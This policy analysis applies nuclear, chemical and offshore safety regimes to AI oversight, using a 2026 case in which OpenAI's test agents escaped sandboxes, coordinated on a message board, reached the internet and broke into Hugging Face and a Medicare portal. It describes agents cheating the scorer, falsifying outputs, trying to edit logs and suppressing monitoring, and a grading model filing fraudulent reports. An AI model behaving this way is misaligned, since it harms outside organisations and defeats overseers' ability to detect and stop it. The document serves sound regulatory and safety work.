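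The auditor would next ask the engineers why the nine versions were not tested. They may have thought that a retrained version was too minor to need testing, in which case the company needs a clearer rule. If managers skipped the tests to meet a deadline, the auditor should look for other shortcuts.

A developer could truthfully claim to have tested all 40 models even if the tests were poor, so the auditor would also need to check their quality. The auditor would run separate tests on versions of the models that don't refuse requests, and look for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming. The claim also doesn't cover what the developer does when a test reveals a dangerous ability, so the auditor would have to check those decisions too.

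Some gaps would remain even at level 3. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests can take so little computing that the accounts might not show it, and someone with enough access could alter the logs. To prevent honest mistakes, the developer could install software that blocks any model without a completed test. An auditor could check this software in a few minutes by asking an engineer to start an untested model.

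## Which features would work for AI developers, tested against the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses tools and works through a task without a person directing each step. OpenAI's records contained signs of trouble from early May, so the case is a good test of whether the methods of older industries could have caught the problem in time.

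### From the first note to the break-in

The agents worked in sandboxes, computers that OpenAI had isolated so that an agent's actions would not affect anything outside. Many of the agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to get out through a shared server that supplied software to the sandboxes. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet.

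In late June, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the server, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. OpenAI closed the route they had used and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login details they had found online to break into Hugging Face, which announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were attacking the company's own network. Staff connected that attack to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

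OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and training had reinforced some complicated forms of cheating.

### What people knew before July

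Another case from the same period became known much later. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails to reconstruct who learned of the breach and when.

The table combines that account with OpenAI's. Its last column is inferred from the wording of California's SB 53, the only one of the three state laws in force at the time.

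| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew at the time | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to leave its sandbox and fails | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said | No |
| 12–13 May | Agents start a message board; one uses a stranger's Hugging Face login | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said | Probably not |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | A team that saw some of this at about that time | Probably not |
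| 19 June | An agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Nobody until August | Probably not |
| 26–27 June | Agents take control of the server, and a security alarm goes off | On-call responders, who advised that the test need not stop | Doubtful |
| 4–5 July | The server crashes, and responders find that agents control it | Response leaders, who did not know what the team had seen in May | Doubtful |
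| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody until 19–20 July | Arguable |

All the events before 10 July were precursors in the broad sense, but some came much closer to a serious accident than others. On 8 May the isolation held. By 26 May it had failed in both respects, and the main remaining safeguards were OpenAI's ability to notice and the defences of whichever company the agents chose to attack. The compromise that responders found on 5 July was a near miss. These rankings are also inferences, although OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

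The Medicare breach and the probing of Hugging Face on 13 May both showed that OpenAI's agents would misuse other people's systems to finish a task. The breach did not lead to the July attack on Hugging Face, and the probing apparently did not either. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher who discovered the probing months later, called it a missed chance to prevent the attack, according to Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns, OpenAI's 'rogue agents probed' Hugging Face*. But neither OpenAI nor the researchers who reviewed the activity found evidence that the probing and the attack were connected.

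The warnings look clearer now than they did then. Outsiders don't know how many alarms like the one on 27 June turned out to be harmless. Stopping the test that day might not have been enough, since the repairs of early July lasted only about a day.

California's law probably did not require a report of any event before July. Nobody was hurt, and no public account suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply. In May the agents broke OpenAI's rules, but they did not obviously deceive anyone. In July they falsified some outputs and tried to edit logs, mainly to trick the software that scored the test. Lawyers could argue about whether that software counts as one of the developer's controls, and whether the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

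A clearer candidate came in October, when OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The EU code's five-day reporting rule for serious cybersecurity breaches might cover the July break-in, if it applies to a model that was never for sale. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report.

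### What came out afterwards

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat convincingly. They had found a way to produce the right answers within four hours, but mistakenly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

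This was an incident-triggered investigation, but OpenAI decided its scope. Three investigators spent six days at the company and took no payment, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, nearly all from one week. The scope excluded the May and June events, the safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies.

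Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* also objected that the investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had closed to its own researchers too. The investigators had to rely on OpenAI's models to read most of the transcripts. One of those models had taken part in the attack, and an AI reader made one deceptive act sound more innocent than it was. One commenter wanted AI companies to give a neutral body the kind of access that the NTSB has. That seems right for serious incidents, because investigators should be able to ask about the weeks before an accident.

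The Medicare breach shows how slowly a warning can reach the government without a set procedure. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but waited until 10 September to email an Australian government inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agent misconduct, most of them from May or June (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). It added four of these that week, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September. Outsiders found other cases first. In September, researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused German wiki, and the company admitted that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment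 disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had made only 27 public. OpenAI replied that its response to the problem had been extensive and transparent, and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major developer faces. No court has ruled on the allegations.

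### Seven features from older industries

The next table lists seven features of the older regimes, the condition each depends on, and whether AI developers meet it. The last two columns are judgements based on the 2026 incidents.

| Feature | What makes it work at home | Do AI developers meet the condition? | What would have to be built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports, ranked by severity | Nuclear: a duty to report and a risk model of each plant | Partly: software records many events, but nobody has a risk model | A duty to report harmless escapes, a rough ranking, and an office that reads the reports |
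| Resident inspectors | Nuclear: daily access and specialists to call on | Partly: there are few sites, but also few qualified people | A right of entry and tools for searching logs |
| Reviews triggered by change | Chemicals: someone recognises the change beforehand | Mostly: training runs and launches leave records | A list of changes that count, and software that blocks unreviewed ones |
| Direct tests of safeguards | Chemicals: few demands between tests | No: agents may probe a safeguard constantly | Tests before each risky run, and drills for staff |
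| Management-system audits | Offshore: a written system, site visits and corrected causes | Partly: companies have frameworks, but auditors lack agreed standards | Audit criteria and deadlines for corrections |
| Assigned auditors with back-checks | Gujarat: a second person can repeat the measurement | Yes for logs, less so for judgements | Preserved logs, a common fund and enough auditors |
| Scrutiny that escalates with findings | Nuclear: agreed grades and the power to stop a plant | No | A severity scale, fixed responses and a power to stop a run |

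### Reporting and ranking near misses

AI developers have an advantage over chemical companies because software can record everything an agent does, while a chemical company can't go back and review every valve operation at its plants. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of billions of past runs.

But a duty to report near misses would have achieved little in May if OpenAI had noticed few of them. Under the precursor formula, with ten precursors per accident, a developer that noticed a quarter of them and reported all of those would have a 71 percent chance of a warning before its first accident, compared with 91 percent if it noticed and reported every precursor. If it still noticed a quarter but reported only half of those, the chance would fall to 56 percent. The law would therefore need to require monitoring as well as reporting.

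METR has proposed that companies systematically log these incidents and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A regulator without a risk model could rank events by how many safeguards failed and how many remained, much as Cooke and colleagues suggested for oil wells. The developer would include blocked escape attempts in a monthly count. If agents reached the internet or took control of a security system, the developer would have to report it within a day, even if the agents did no harm. Under these rules, the developer would have had to report the events of 26 May urgently, more than six weeks before the break-in.

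As with offshore operators, the companies that look hardest for problems risk being punished for it. California's lawsuit relies partly on incidents that OpenAI acknowledged. Lawmakers could keep promptly filed near-miss reports out of lawsuits for damages, as Congress did with the NTSB's conclusions, and still penalise companies that conceal incidents.

### Inspectors inside the company

By 5 July, three groups at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem. A resident inspector who attended the security team's meetings and talked to researchers might have connected what they had seen. Suppose the inspector had a 60 percent chance of hearing about each sighting and, after hearing about it, a 50 percent chance of understanding its importance. If the sightings were independent, the chance of recognising the importance of at least one would be about two in three.

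The resident inspectors' experience at Davis-Besse is a reason to doubt the second of those figures. An inspector at an AI developer would also need software to search the logs, because nobody could read the work of 1,200 agents in a week. The inspector would also need to be able to call someone who could stop a test. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders let the test continue after linking the alarm to agents using a message board.

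Placing two resident inspectors at each of six developers would take only 12 people, so the main difficulty is finding people with the right skills. Australia plans to set up an AI safety regulator, with independent assessments of models and large fines for companies that refuse them. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the head of the country's computing society asks where the staff will come from. A regulator could start with one resident inspector at each developer and a shared team of specialists.

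### Reviews when something changes

A review before public release would have missed the main model in the July incident, because OpenAI was never going to release it. The review has to come earlier, but waiting until a developer first gives a new model tools or connects it to other systems might be too late, because the message board of May began during training. The sensible trigger for the review is the first training run in which a model can act on real computers.

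A restart after a serious failure should also count as a change. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, repaired it and restarted the tests two days later. An outside reviewer might have asked whether agents could still communicate with each other in some other way. The reviewer might not have found the new route, which relied on a flaw that nobody knew about, but could have insisted on live monitoring for the first few days.

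OpenAI announced on the day of the lawsuit that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). It matters a great deal whether the monitoring covers models the company does not intend to release.

### Testing safeguards that agents are also testing

Testing a relief valve once a year works because the plant rarely needs the valve. The invented plant needs it once every 20 years, so a perfect annual test finds a jammed valve before it is next needed about 97 percent of the time. Suppose instead agents probe a sandbox for weaknesses once a day on average, and the developer tests it once a month. If a gap opens at a random time and the agents' next probe would find it, the developer's test comes first only about 3 percent of the time.

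Periodic tests therefore protect poorly against agents that are constantly trying to escape a sandbox. The developer needs to test the sandbox before each risky run, using an attacker at least as capable as the model inside, and needs a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first. OpenAI now plans regular automated attacks on its own systems and several independent layers of security.

A simpler check would have been useful in June. An auditor could have asked an engineer to show which safeguards were on, and discovered that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards from its public products to the test. When the company ran the review system from those products on transcripts from the incident, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The case resembles Piper Alpha, where the crew kept the fire pumps on manual.

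The other is a drill in which a tester would play an escaping agent and measure how long the staff took to stop the run. The alarm of 27 June worked, so a test of the alarm alone would have given a good result.

### Auditing the company, then checking the auditor

Forty-five days passed between the first internet access and the start of the break-in, so an annual audit at a random time would have had a 12 percent chance of falling in that period. OpenAI has since decided to centralise its incident response, which suggests that researchers had lacked a reliable way to pass sightings to the security team. If this weakness behind the delay had existed for more than 45 days, the audit would have had a better chance of finding it, but outsiders can't tell how long it existed.

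An auditor could have looked for this weakness by choosing a few strange events that researchers had noticed and asking what happened next. The auditor should also ask how the company decides to assign an event to one department. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the July attack mainly as a security issue and only later as a problem with how its models pursue goals. The slow email to Australia would be another obvious finding, because a company whose agents can reach other people's computers needs a procedure for warning the owners.

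Back-checks could work better here than in most safety audits, because a second auditor can read exactly the same stored transcripts as the first. Anthropic's experience suggests that they are worth doing. It searched 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and found three incidents in which its models had broken out of tests, but it missed a fourth. It discovered the missing transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR for an outside review, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

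Two separate searches would also give an estimate of how many incidents both had missed. Suppose a developer finds 30 incidents in a set of logs, an assigned auditor finds 20, and ten are on both lists. The developer found half of the auditor's 20, so if the searches were independent, it probably found about half of all the incidents. The total would then be about 60, with about 20 on neither list. The true number would probably be higher, because an incident that one search misses tends to be hard for the other to find.

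For this to work, the auditor should not rely only on the developer's models. Forlini reported that on 6 October, one of the models OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. The regulator would also have to pay for the search. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing to study about a week of activity, which is more than many small audit firms could afford.

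### When findings should stop a test

OpenAI labels some of its published cases "critical", but the label doesn't require any action. The NRC's table is useful because it sets the response to each finding, so managers with a deadline can't negotiate it. An equivalent for AI might require a developer to pause a test if agents accessed the internet without permission, and to get outside approval before restarting if they took control of a security system. Under those rules, OpenAI would have paused in late May, provided the team that noticed the internet access had reported it, and would have needed approval to restart in July.

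Rules are easy to fit to a known accident, so a regulator would have to test them on many other incidents to see how often they would have stopped harmless work. A fixed response also depends on someone recognising the event that should trigger it. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant kept its green ratings because nobody had recognised the problem there.

At present, the main way to escalate is to sue after the damage is done. California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, but they could be far higher under a different count. The court orders may matter more than the penalties, but they would come many months after the first warning.

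### Where the comparison is weakest

An NRC analyst can estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. AI developers have no accepted failure rates to multiply. The method may also be invalid for AI, because it assumes that safeguards fail independently, while agents search for weaknesses that work together and tell each other what they find. Agents also make a very large number of attempts, and safeguards that failed once in a million runs would fail about 1,000 times in a billion.

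A regulator can still roughly rank events, as the NRC did before it had a model of every plant. It could also learn faster than the NRC. A developer runs so many tests that it could apply stricter monitoring to a random half of them and compare how often agents broke the rules in each half, which would provide evidence within weeks about whether the monitoring works.

AI models also change faster than industrial plants. OpenAI started training the main model in the July incident in May or June and shut it down on 25 July, so an annual audit could have missed it entirely. This is a strong argument against relying on audits of individual models, but a much weaker one against audits of management, because the same teams and procedures will handle the next model.

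Because there are so few AI developers, auditors depend on a few clients and a regulator has little to compare. But the regulator can also watch every developer all the time. The NRC and OSHA have to decide which sites to visit less often, which an AI regulator would hardly need to do.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Developers have real secrets, some of which a thief could use, but METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and read the agents' raw reasoning. They stated publicly that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A government inspector could work the same way, with a legal right to choose the questions.

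OpenAI told ITPro that the field had no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour. Its framework gives priority to new mechanisms and surprising findings, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). That is reasonable for research, but a regulator would care at least as much about a known failure that kept recurring, because it would mean the company had not fixed the cause. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with others. Meanwhile, regulators could begin with a rule that doesn't depend on a theory of AI risk, such as requiring a report whenever an agent enters another organisation's computers without permission.

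The most awkward difference is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. If a new model misbehaves less often in tests than the old one but also recognises more of the tests, the results may overstate its improvement.

Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in one test out of ten when it doesn't recognise the test, and never when it does. If it never recognises a test, an evaluator who requires 29 clean tests has less than a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing it. If it recognises four tests out of five at random, the evaluator must require 149 for the same assurance. If it recognises every test of a certain kind, no number of those tests will reveal the danger, just as repeated audits can't find a defect that no auditor can see.

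Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, and they attacked in order to cheat on it. Even so, an auditor should give more weight to records of ordinary work than to a staged exam. The auditor could randomly sample last month's agent jobs inside the company and check what the agents did when a task was impossible.
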